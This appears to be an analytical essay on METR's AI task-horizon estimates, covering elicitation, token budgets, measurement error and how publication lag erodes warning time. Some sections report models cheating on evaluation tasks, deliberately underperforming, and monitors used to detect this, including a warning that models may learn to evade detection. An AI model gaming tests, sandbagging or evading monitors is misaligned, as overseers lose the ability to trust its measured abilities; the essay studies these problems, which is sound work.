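A limit that was reasonable when a benchmark came out can also become too low. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, gives the example of PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers. The human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. joelbkr argues that the agents' shorter time limit was defensible in April 2025 because the best models then stopped improving after a few hours.

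### Several attempts and several agents

METR uses an agent's average success rate over its runs, but someone who needs only one working answer can make several attempts and keep the best. The evaluator could also do this during the original test, but would then be measuring something different, because choosing the best attempt requires the user to have some way to recognise a correct answer.

When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit again after a first answer, scores rose by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.4 on TerminalBench. They counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was correct, so a user who couldn't tell which one was right would gain less. Telling the model whether each answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.1 points with this feedback and 9.1 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting added 16.0 points with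 feedback and 12.7 without.

METR's results for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of how much selection could add to a horizon. GPT-5 failed every time on only about a third of the tasks near its two-hour horizon. With unlimited attempts and a perfect way to recognise success, it would complete the other two thirds instead of half, provided that the ones it always failed stayed out of reach. Two thirds means odds of two to one. If the curve keeps the same steepness $\beta$, the new horizon $h'$ satisfies

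$$\left(\frac{h'}{h}\right)^{\beta} = 2, \qquad \frac{h'}{h} = 2^{1/\beta}$$

GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% horizon of 26 minutes give a $\beta$ of about 0.83. The 50% horizon would then be about 2.3 times as long, or a little over five hours.

In November 2025, METR calculated a more generous upper limit by combining the best result that any agent had achieved on each task. An agent with all of those results would have a horizon of about 10 hours, almost four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warned that this figure greatly overstates real ability, because METR chose the luckiest agent for each task after seeing the results, and some of those results may involve cheating.

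Several agents can also divide the work or check one another. Triframe does this on a small scale. METR's preliminary measurements suggested that GPT-5 did better with Triframe than with ReAct, and that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct. McFadyen and colleagues tested independent attempts run in parallel. Splitting a fixed budget among these attempts helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least on tasks such as software engineering, where each step changes the files the agent is working on. A new attempt at such a task probably has to repeat much of the earlier work. Neither result shows how far a large, well-organised team of agents could extend a horizon.

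### Further training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through a short period of extra training for a particular kind of task. An evaluator needs suitable examples and time to do it, and the developer must have published the weights or offer a way to train the model. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, which means that many people with access could afford it.

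METR's comparison of scaffolds did not include GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained for coding. METR thought this version might be much better at using Codex but doubted, without measuring it, that it would more than double the horizon. Even a doubling would equal one full doubling time of progress.

The developer may already know of improvements that the evaluator doesn't. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this. Such an assurance also can't cover methods discovered later.

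### What the gains are worth in months

The formula $m = D \log_2 g$ converts these gains into months of progress. The smallest gain in the table comes from faulty tasks. When METR reviewed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failures, it found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the agent didn't have. Removing them raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

| Gain | Factor | Months if horizons double every 3.6 months | Months if they double every 7 months |
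|---|---|---|---|
| Seven faulty tasks removed, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.28 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited attempts with perfect selection, GPT-5 (calculated) | 2.3 | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, cybersecurity | 7 | 10 | 20 |

A doubling time from the same tasks is better for converting the cybersecurity gain into months. AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024 with the 2.5-million-token limit, so a chart with that limit would take about 13 months to rise from 2 hours to 14. With 50 million tokens, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper, which implies a doubling time of roughly 2.9 months. At that rate, the frontier with the larger budget would have passed 2 hours about eight months before it reached 14.

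The measurement lag should use the eight-month figure, because the lag counts how long ago the frontier passed the published level. The figure is approximate, since AISI's two trends cover different periods, and it applies to an evaluator that uses a 2.5-million-token limit for cybersecurity. METR's limits were already three to thirteen times as high. The scaffold and token experiments give no reason to add more than a small amount to the lag for METR's software estimates up to early 2026.

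### Runs in which the model cheats

METR usually scores cheating as failure, which can understate a model's ability because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task properly. Scoring the run as a success instead would credit the model with work it didn't do.

A few runs can change the estimated horizon substantially. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used an AI monitor to check 385 runs. The monitor flagged 27, and staff judged that 14 of those were cheating. Scoring those 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

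The effect was larger for later OpenAI models. The news site gentic.news reported METR's two estimates for GPT-5.4, and METR published the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Horizon if cheating counts as failure | If it counts as success | Factor | Months at a 3.6-month doubling time | Months at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.75 hours | 3.8 hours | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
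| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 2.3 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | Over 270 hours | Over 24 | Over 16 | Over 32 |

The factor in the last row is so large because METR's suite has few very long tasks, and their scoring largely determines where the curve crosses 50%. When METR discarded Sol's cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. The row therefore does not mean that Sol, which METR judged to be close to other leading models, was 16 months ahead of the lower figure.

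Better elicitation could reduce this uncertainty. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats. If clearer instructions led Sol to attempt the long tasks without cheating, some of the failures might become legitimate successes, which would raise the horizon without any change to the model.

How cheating is scored can change the trend. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, counting every case of cheating as a failure lowers their horizons by a larger factor and makes progress look slower than it is. Counting every case as a success would exaggerate progress.

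### Models that perform below their ability

A model might also deliberately do worse on a test than it could. Higher budgets wouldn't necessarily reveal this, so evaluators look for separate evidence.

Before GPT-5's release in August 2025, METR used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and it also found many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading.

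METR did a similar check on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged seven runs as possible underperformance, but human reviewers found that all seven were false alarms. In an earlier test on artificial examples of reasoning about underperforming, the monitor had caught 79%. METR called its evidence weak and said it might not have found direct signs even if the model had been holding back.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was less likely to have a large hidden ability because its measured horizon was consistent with the existing trend, its scores on other benchmarks and OpenAI's expectations. These comparisons could miss a small shortfall in measured performance, or one that affected every test in the same way. In its later report on Sol, METR warned that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

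### Whether standard testing is enough for a trend

An evaluator that tests every model in the same way could reply that all its horizons are too low by the same factor, which leaves the trend unchanged. For example, removing METR's faulty tasks raised the horizons of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28%, so the improvement from one to the other stayed the same.

In cybersecurity, however, AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, which is why its trend was steeper with the larger limit. Its study with Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed, while many earlier models soon stopped improving as the budget grew. Evaluations with a fixed low limit therefore underestimate both the newest models' abilities and the speed of progress.

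The evidence on software is more mixed. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models could solve more tasks on every benchmark they analysed, and that on FrontierMath the two oldest models stopped benefiting from extra tokens sooner than most later ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, a model's age had no clear relation to whether it was still improving at the limit. AISI notes that, judging by METR's results, the gains it found in cybersecurity may not extend to all software tasks.

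On balance, the evidence supports using METR's trend for models up to early 2026, because more tokens and other scaffolds hardly changed the horizons METR tested. It supports the trend less well after that, because longer tasks need far larger budgets. Suppose METR's tests measured models' full horizons at the start of a year but only half of their horizons at the end. If the measured doubling time was 3.6 months, the true one would be about 2.8 months.

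## How far the published number can be off in either direction

METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 only 15 days after Anthropic released the model, but the estimate was very imprecise. After a correction in March 2026, METR put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The true horizon could be less than half the published one, or more than five times as long. An error that large could matter more than a delay of a few months. METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

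### When a model passes most of the longest tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, an evaluator needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026, METR's 1.1 suite had few such tasks left. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a METR staff member, the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded at over 80% of the suite's tasks.

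Doubling a model's horizon then changes its expected success rate only slightly. Opus 4.6's success curve has a steepness $\beta$ of about 0.6. With that steepness, a model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed 37% of the time on a 30-hour task, about the longest in the suite, and a model with a 24-hour horizon should succeed 47% of the time. The difference is also about ten percentage points on eight-hour tasks. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a model with double the horizon should complete only about three more of them. A model's estimate can therefore double or halve because three tasks happen to suit it or are badly written.

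Running the same tasks again adds little information. In their October 2026 re-analysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, that figure would have been about 60%.

METR's tasks also put a tighter lower bound than upper bound on the horizon. A model with a three-hour horizon would fail many of the existing tasks, but models with horizons of 50 and 100 hours would differ mainly on tasks that METR doesn't have. The upper end of Opus 4.6's interval is therefore 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is the estimate divided by 2.3.

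Relative to its estimate, Mythos Preview's interval is narrower than Opus 4.6's, even though METR listed Mythos Preview with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR calculates its intervals by resampling its existing tasks and attempts. This measures how much the estimate depends on which of those tasks are in the sample, but not how the model would do on longer tasks. The method also treats human completion times as exact. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%.

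### Building longer tasks

The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Longer tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people do each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting task design. Failed attempts would add to the total, because METR bases a task's length on the successful ones.

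METR could hire more people to work in parallel, but each attempt would still take at least four working days, and staff would have to design and test the tasks first. Meanwhile, the models keep improving. Suppose METR starts building tasks four times as long as the best model's horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model's horizon will reach that length 7.2 months later. A suite that took six months to build would be useful for little more than a month before the best model could do half of its tasks.

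With the tasks METR added in November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues could report a horizon of 27 hours, where METR could previously say only "16 hours or more". But Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates. In March, METR checked its earlier estimates against tasks that people had also completed, and calculated that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. For single timed attempts, 80% were within a factor of about three. The new tasks therefore reduce the need to extrapolate beyond the longest tasks in the suite, but they may introduce larger errors in the task lengths.

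A consistent error in task lengths would also distort the trend. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa passed on a colleague's concern that most of the longer tasks had no human timings. If staff had consistently misjudged how long those tasks take, they could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

The relationship between human time and difficulty for AI may also not continue beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could flatten again, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes. Horizons would then jump across the flat range with only a small gain in ability. If it became steeper instead, horizons would appear to stall while models kept improving.

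### Errors in the analysis

In March 2026, METR examined how much its results depended on its method of analysis. Most of the reasonable changes it tried shortened the newest models' 50% horizons.

One of these changes corrected a mistake in METR's fitting procedure, which had penalized steep curves (a common technique called regularization) and so made every fitted curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

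The choice of curve made a larger difference. METR's logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Other reasonable curves shortened recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

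Noise in the task lengths has a less certain effect. If METR's lengths contain random errors, the tasks it lists as longest will tend to be ones whose lengths it overestimated, so a model that passes them gets credit for more difficulty than it overcame. METR tried to measure this by adding more noise to the data and extrapolating the change in horizons back to zero noise. This suggested that the horizons of the most capable models should be about 30% shorter, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. As a simpler check, METR capped every task at eight hours, which shortened recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

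The right correction depends on the kind of noise in the recorded task times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's individual runs, distinguishes two kinds. In the first, recorded times scatter around the true ones, which flattens the fitted curve. In the second, true times scatter around the recorded ones, which doesn't flatten it. Timed attempts probably produce the first kind, but a researcher who estimates the same round figure for several similar tasks may produce the second. METR relied on estimates for most of its longest tasks, so its 30% correction may be too large.

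The corrections also overlap, so adding them up would overstate their combined effect. When METR adjusted for noise, four different curves gave Opus 4.6 horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, a much narrower range than before the adjustment. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced those figures to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR suspects instead that Opus 4.6 is very good at the optimisation problems among them, which would mean that a few tasks can change the estimate considerably.

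In their October 2026 re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible relationship than the straight line, and it predicted results on unseen tasks better. The estimates changed most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and hardly at all for the strongest. This is only limited reassurance about the newest models, because they compared the new estimates with a version of METR's method that uses the same steepness for every model. According to METR's March figures, that version already gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of only about 8.4 hours. The re-analysis also assumes that the human times are accurate, so it doesn't address the noise.

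Some changes to METR's method would make horizons longer. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it sets a task's length, although someone giving up after six hours is evidence that the task is long. Including these attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. Using an ordinary average of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would make the average times about 25% longer, according to METR's January note. But the note also says that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired, so using their times would make the tasks shorter.

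### What the errors are worth in months

The table converts these errors into months of progress, using $m = D \log_2 g$ and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Change or possible error | Effect on the published horizon | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on steep curves | Up to 20% shorter | Up to 1.2 |
| Adjusting for noise in task lengths | About 30% shorter, very uncertain | 1.9 |
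| Choosing another reasonable curve | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 2.2 |
| Leaving out public tasks, Opus 4.6 | 40% shorter | 2.7 |
| Including people's failed attempts | 28 to 47% longer | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| A factor-of-two error | Half or twice as long | 3.6 |
| Lower end of Opus 4.6's interval | 5.3 hours instead of 12 | 4.2 |
| Upper end of Opus 4.6's interval | 66 hours instead of 12 | 8.9 |

A factor-of-two error in the horizon equals one doubling time, which is seven months at the older, slower pace and 3.6 months at the faster one. Even 3.6 months is slightly more than the usual lag on publication day, which is about three months (an internal lead of about two months plus a publication delay of two to five weeks). For a single recent model, the error in the horizon can easily be larger than the lag.

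METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's task horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa admitted in the January note to having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. That difference equals 3.2 months of progress.

The lag still matters because it always makes the published number too low, whereas error in the estimate can go either way. If METR's horizons are too long, the error and the lag can cancel. Suppose METR publishes 12 hours for a model whose true horizon is 6, and the frontier is three months ahead. The frontier's true horizon is then about 10.7 hours, so the published 12 is nearly right. This cancellation is unreliable because it requires an overstatement of about the right size.

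Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual horizon estimates, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks tends to affect all models in the same direction. This helps more with estimating the growth rate than with judging whether the best model can do a 20-hour task today.

### Success on delegated research tasks

A horizon can also be accurate for METR's tasks and still overstate how useful a model is at work. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported that coding agents had completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them, up from 23% in March. On METR's suite, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete roughly 80 to 90% of three-hour tasks, depending on how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

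Success rates differ widely between kinds of work, which the average does not show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had required human intervention, and that OpenAI's success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

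In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the November figures and similar ones from Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading. Naam converted the models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR horizons. At an 80% success rate, these were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

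Naam argues that benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real ones because evaluators need tasks that a computer can score. METR largely agrees, warning on its horizon page that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Newsroom America adds that reinforcement learning has made AI better at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

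### Replies to Naam

Some of the gap comes from using an index to extrapolate. The conversion gives the best model on 1 September an 80% horizon of nearly 27 hours, but the longest *50%* horizon METR measured in November was 27 hours. A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon, by a factor of four for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about ten for Opus 4.6. Applying those factors to the November measurement gives an 80% horizon of roughly 3 to 7 hours. That is still 13 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so most of the disagreement remains, but the ratio of 133 is mainly due to the extrapolation.

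Naam also addresses the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain part of the 133-fold ratio, which uses the best model from any company, but not the 33-fold ratio, because there Naam compared OpenAI's results with the converted horizon of the matching model.

Impossible tasks could matter much more. Someone at METR or elsewhere has usually shown that a benchmark task can be done, but a researcher may ask an agent to implement an idea that can't work. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With a $\beta$ of 0.6, the impossible tasks shorten its 80% horizon by a factor of about ten, but its 50% horizon by a factor of less than two. The 80% horizon is therefore an unreliable basis for comparing real work with a benchmark.

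At 50%, the gap is smaller. A curve through OpenAI's two results, 80% success at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours, crosses 50% at a little over two hours. METR's estimate is 27 hours, about 13 times as long. Part of this gap may come from whose working time OpenAI uses to measure task length. METR uses the time a newcomer to the project would need, which can be 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code would take. If OpenAI uses the time its own researchers would need, that alone could account for most of the gap.

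The choice of tasks also complicates the comparison. Researchers may delegate only the work they expect an agent to handle, which would make agents look more capable than they are across all research. As agents improve, researchers may also delegate harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. Neither effect occurs in METR's suite, because every model attempts the same tasks.

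This makes it hard to test Naam's further claim that the gap is growing. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled after March. If the later figure describes October, that improvement corresponds to a 50% horizon doubling every 2.8 months with a $\beta$ of 0.6, or every 4.6 months with a $\beta$ of 1. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is between the two. Both results could be right if agents' success on long tasks has improved faster than their reliability on short ones.

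### Why a constant overstatement leaves the delay unchanged

Suppose that METR's horizons are always $c$ times as long as the horizons for useful work. If $H(t)$ is the frontier's horizon on METR's tasks, its horizon for useful work is $H(t)/c$. With a measurement lag of $L$ months, the frontier is ahead of the published model by the factor

$$\frac{H(t)/c}{H(t-L)/c} = \frac{H(t)}{H(t-L)} = 2^{L/D}$$

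The overstatement $c$ doesn't change how many months the internal model is ahead, because it divides both models' horizons by the same factor. If $c$ is 13, a public model with a 27-hour horizon can do useful tasks of about two hours, and an internal model with a 40-hour horizon can do useful tasks of about three hours, but the internal model is still about two months ahead.

METR reports some evidence on its horizon page that other kinds of work show exponential trends similar to software's, though with very different horizons. For tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

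If Naam is right that the overstatement is growing, useful ability doubles more slowly than METR's horizons, so the frontier would gain less during the same three-month lag. If useful horizons double every 7 months instead of every 3.6, they would grow by a factor of 1.3 over those three months instead of 1.8.

A constant overstatement changes when a given level of useful ability arrives, but not how long published estimates take to show it. A factor of 13 is 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months at the recent pace, so agents that can do a week of real research unaided would arrive about that much later than METR's chart suggests.

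## How many months of warning the lag takes

The table adds up the three parts of the measurement lag, in months, for a low, a middle and a high case. The lag is counted up to the day an evaluator publishes a horizon. The figures leave out errors in the horizon itself, which may be too high or too low.

| Part of the lag | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal lead | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
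| Publication delay | 0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Late elicitation | 0 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Total | 1.4 | 4.0 | 9.6 |

### Where the figures come from

The middle figure for the internal lead is Brinton's average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models, converted to time using METR's main estimate of Anthropic's growth rate. The low figure uses the top of METR's confidence interval for that rate, and it happens to match the 42 days Anthropic's partners waited for Mythos Preview. The high figure is the 105 days between Anthropic's staff getting Mythos Preview and the public getting Fable 5.

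An independent guess is close to the middle figure. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck guesses that the private information an outside researcher would gain by working at an AI company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That information includes everything an employee learns, including how companies train models to behave safely, so the guess is only loosely comparable with a lead in capability.

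Some past leads were longer than the high case. By Buck's count, OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Buck thinks companies now release models fairly soon after training and testing them. The four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) confirmed that they had shared their best internal models, and METR found none significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models of 19 May. So within about three months, the public knew of models at least about as capable as those, although it still couldn't use Mythos Preview.

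The low figure for the publication delay is zero days, because METR published its reports on o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day OpenAI released each model. The middle figure is 36 days, the median for models released since mid-November 2025. The high figure is 77 days, which is how long METR took to publish its estimate for Gemini 3 Pro.

The evidence is weakest for late elicitation. METR experimented with scaffolds and tokens and found almost no further gain for models up to early 2026, so the low figure is zero. The middle figure is an unmeasured allowance, set at half the gain from removing seven faulty tasks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It corresponds to a true horizon about 14% longer than the published one. The high figure is one doubling, the most that METR thought a version of GPT-5 trained for coding might gain. Larger gains are possible when an agent can check its own score. Jurkovic,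 a forecaster who later joined METR's November update, guessed in 2025 that keeping the best of several attempts was equivalent to four to eight months of progress on RE-Bench.

### Intervals that overlap

These parts can be added only if they don't overlap. When METR tests a model before release, the testing happens during the internal lead, so only the time after release counts toward the publication delay.

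METR published Mythos Preview's task horizon on 8 May, 73 days after Anthropic's staff got the model, so the lag was 2.4 months. Adding the 105 days the public waited for a comparable model, Fable 5, to the 31 days between Anthropic's announcement and METR's publication would give 136 days. That overstates the lag by 63 days, because METR published the horizon a month before Fable 5 came out.

The high case takes its internal lead and its publication delay from different models, so the two don't overlap. It also includes a doubling from late elicitation. No known model had all three, so the total of 9.6 months would take an unlucky combination.

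Over the year to November 2026, the newest estimate was 3.2 months old on average, so the average lag in the middle case is 2.1 + 3.2 + 0.7 = 6.0 months. The 3.2 months already include the 1.2-month publication delay, so adding it separately would count it twice.

### From a working week to a working month

Suppose, for illustration, that a government sets its alarm level at a task horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and its danger level at 167 hours, a working month. The danger level is 4.2 times the alarm level, or 2.06 doublings above it. The frontier would take 14.4 months to go from one to the other if horizons double every 7 months, and 7.4 months if they double every 3.6 months, the pace Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November.

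The table subtracts each lag from those two periods. It also covers a reader who extends the trend line through release dates instead of waiting for a published 40-hour horizon. That reader avoids the publication delay but still loses warning time to the internal lead and any late elicitation.

| Reader and case | Lag | Left of 14.4 months | Share lost | Left of 7.4 months | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
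| Waits, low | 1.4 | 13.0 | 10% | 6.0 | 19% |
| Waits, middle | 4.0 | 10.4 | 28% | 3.4 | 54% |
| Waits, high | 9.6 | 4.8 | 67% | −2.2 | 129% |
| Extends the trend, low | 1.4 | 13.0 | 10% | 6.0 | 19% |
| Extends the trend, middle | 2.8 | 11.6 | 19% | 4.6 | 38% |
| Extends the trend, high | 7.1 | 7.3 | 49% | 0.3 | 96% |

In the middle case at the current pace, a government that waits loses just over half of its warning and has 3.4 months left. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 85 days, or 2.8 months, from its first day to the published report. A government that responded to the alarm by commissioning a similar investigation would get the results about two and a half weeks before the frontier reached the danger level.

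The table uses the same lag at both paces, which slightly overstates the warning left at the slower one. At a 7-month doubling time, the middle allowance for late elicitation would be 1.4 months instead of 0.7, and the high allowance would be 7 months instead of 3.6. The government would then have 9.8 months left in the middle case and 1.4 in the high case.

The table treats 167 hours as a true figure. If the government instead read both levels off the evaluator's chart, a constant elicitation shortfall would cancel out, and the warning at the faster pace would be 4.1 months in the middle case and 1.4 months in the high case.

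The middle case also assumes that the evaluator tests the first public model to reach 40 hours. If it skips that model, the alarm comes only with the next estimate. With the average-day lag of 6.0 months, a government that waits for the alarm has 8.4 months left at the slower pace and 1.4 at the faster one. Extending the trend avoids this wait too. A reader who also moves the line 2.1 months earlier, to allow for internal use, loses only the 0.7 months for elicitation.

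### Recognising a faster trend

That advantage depends on knowing the trend. Suppose the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6, and a reader disregards any horizon within a factor of two of the old trend line, because a single estimate can easily be wrong by that much. Each month, the frontier now gains 1/3.6 of a doubling instead of 1/7. It is a factor of two above the old line after

$$t = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{3.6}-\frac{1}{7}} \approx 7.4 \text{ months}$$

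The internal lead and publication delay add 3.3 months to the lag, so the reader has convincing evidence 10.7 months after the change. This assumes that the elicitation shortfall is constant, in which case it moves the whole line and can be ignored here.

In the worked example, suppose the pace changes on the day the frontier reaches 40 hours. The alarm goes off 3.3 months later. A reader who trusts the old trend then expects the frontier to take another 11.1 months to reach the danger level of 167 hours, but it takes 4.1. The frontier reaches that level 7.4 months after the change, which is also when it leaves the factor-of-two band (a coincidence of the numbers chosen). A published horizon shows the faster trend 3.3 months after that, when the frontier is at about 315 hours.

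A reader can detect the change sooner from several models than from one. When the reader fits a line through them, random errors partly cancel, and later models carry more weight because they have had longer to depart from the old trend. If the errors are independent, the strength of the evidence depends on the sum of the squares of each model's months since the change. A single model needs 7.4 months, which gives a total of about 55. Five models, dated one, two, three, four and five months after the change, give the same total (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 55). The reader can then recognise the change after five months plus the lag, or 8.3 months. In the example, that is still almost a month after the frontier reaches 167 hours.

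ErnestScribbler found that errors shared by all the models mostly don't change the slope, so they matter little here. The larger practical obstacle is a shortage of estimates. METR seems to have added no frontier model to its chart for about six months after 8 May 2026, so there were no new estimates to average.

The actual change of pace took about as long to confirm as the one in the example. METR noted in March 2025 that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January 2026 revision, that suggestion rested on only six data points and was quite speculative until the revision confirmed it ten months later. The post still predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

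A change is also hard to detect when the record before it is short. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

The speedup at Anthropic took even longer to reach the public in full. The pace of progress there roughly doubled from October 2025, and METR reported this on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had already published a lower estimate, but the report still surprised professional AI forecasters. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

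The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's findings to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. All of the forecasters now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

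### Cotra's January forecast

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, of the longest 50% horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours. She gave a one-in-five chance that the horizon would be under 15 hours, and the same chance that it would be too long for METR to measure well, probably around 40 hours or more.

When Cotra made the forecast on 14 January, the longest published horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which had been public for 51 days. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 34 days earlier, but METR did not publish that model's longer horizon until three weeks after the forecast. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 22 days after the forecast, so some Anthropic staff were probably already using a version of it when Cotra wrote. METR published a horizon for Opus 4.6 on 20 February and later revised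 it to about 12 hours.

Cotra explained in March that she had arrived at 24 hours by taking the long-term trend, which implied somewhat less than 20, and raising it a little in case the recent pace was faster. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed that agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

That revision combines a higher starting point with a faster trend. Going from 4.8 hours at Opus 4.5's release to 24 hours by 31 December means doubling every 5.7 months. At that pace, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours on 5 February gives about 45 hours by the same date. Reaching 100 hours from the same start requires doubling every 3.5 months.

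| Forecast for 31 December 2026 | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January forecast | 4.8 hours | 5.7 months | 24 hours |
| New start, same pace | 12 hours | 5.7 months | 45 hours |
| March guess | 12 hours | 3.5 months | 100 hours |

The whole revision is 2.06 doublings. The new starting point accounts for 0.9 of them, or about 44%, and the faster pace accounts for the other 56%. The lag can explain at most the share from the new starting point, since without the lag Cotra might have known about Opus 4.6 in January.

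Even that part may be partly measurement error. Cotra's January pace would have given Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 6.5 hours, within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A reader replying to *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the model's 80% horizon was almost exactly on the existing straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. On the other hand, Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were estimated to take over eight hours. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, but she found it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

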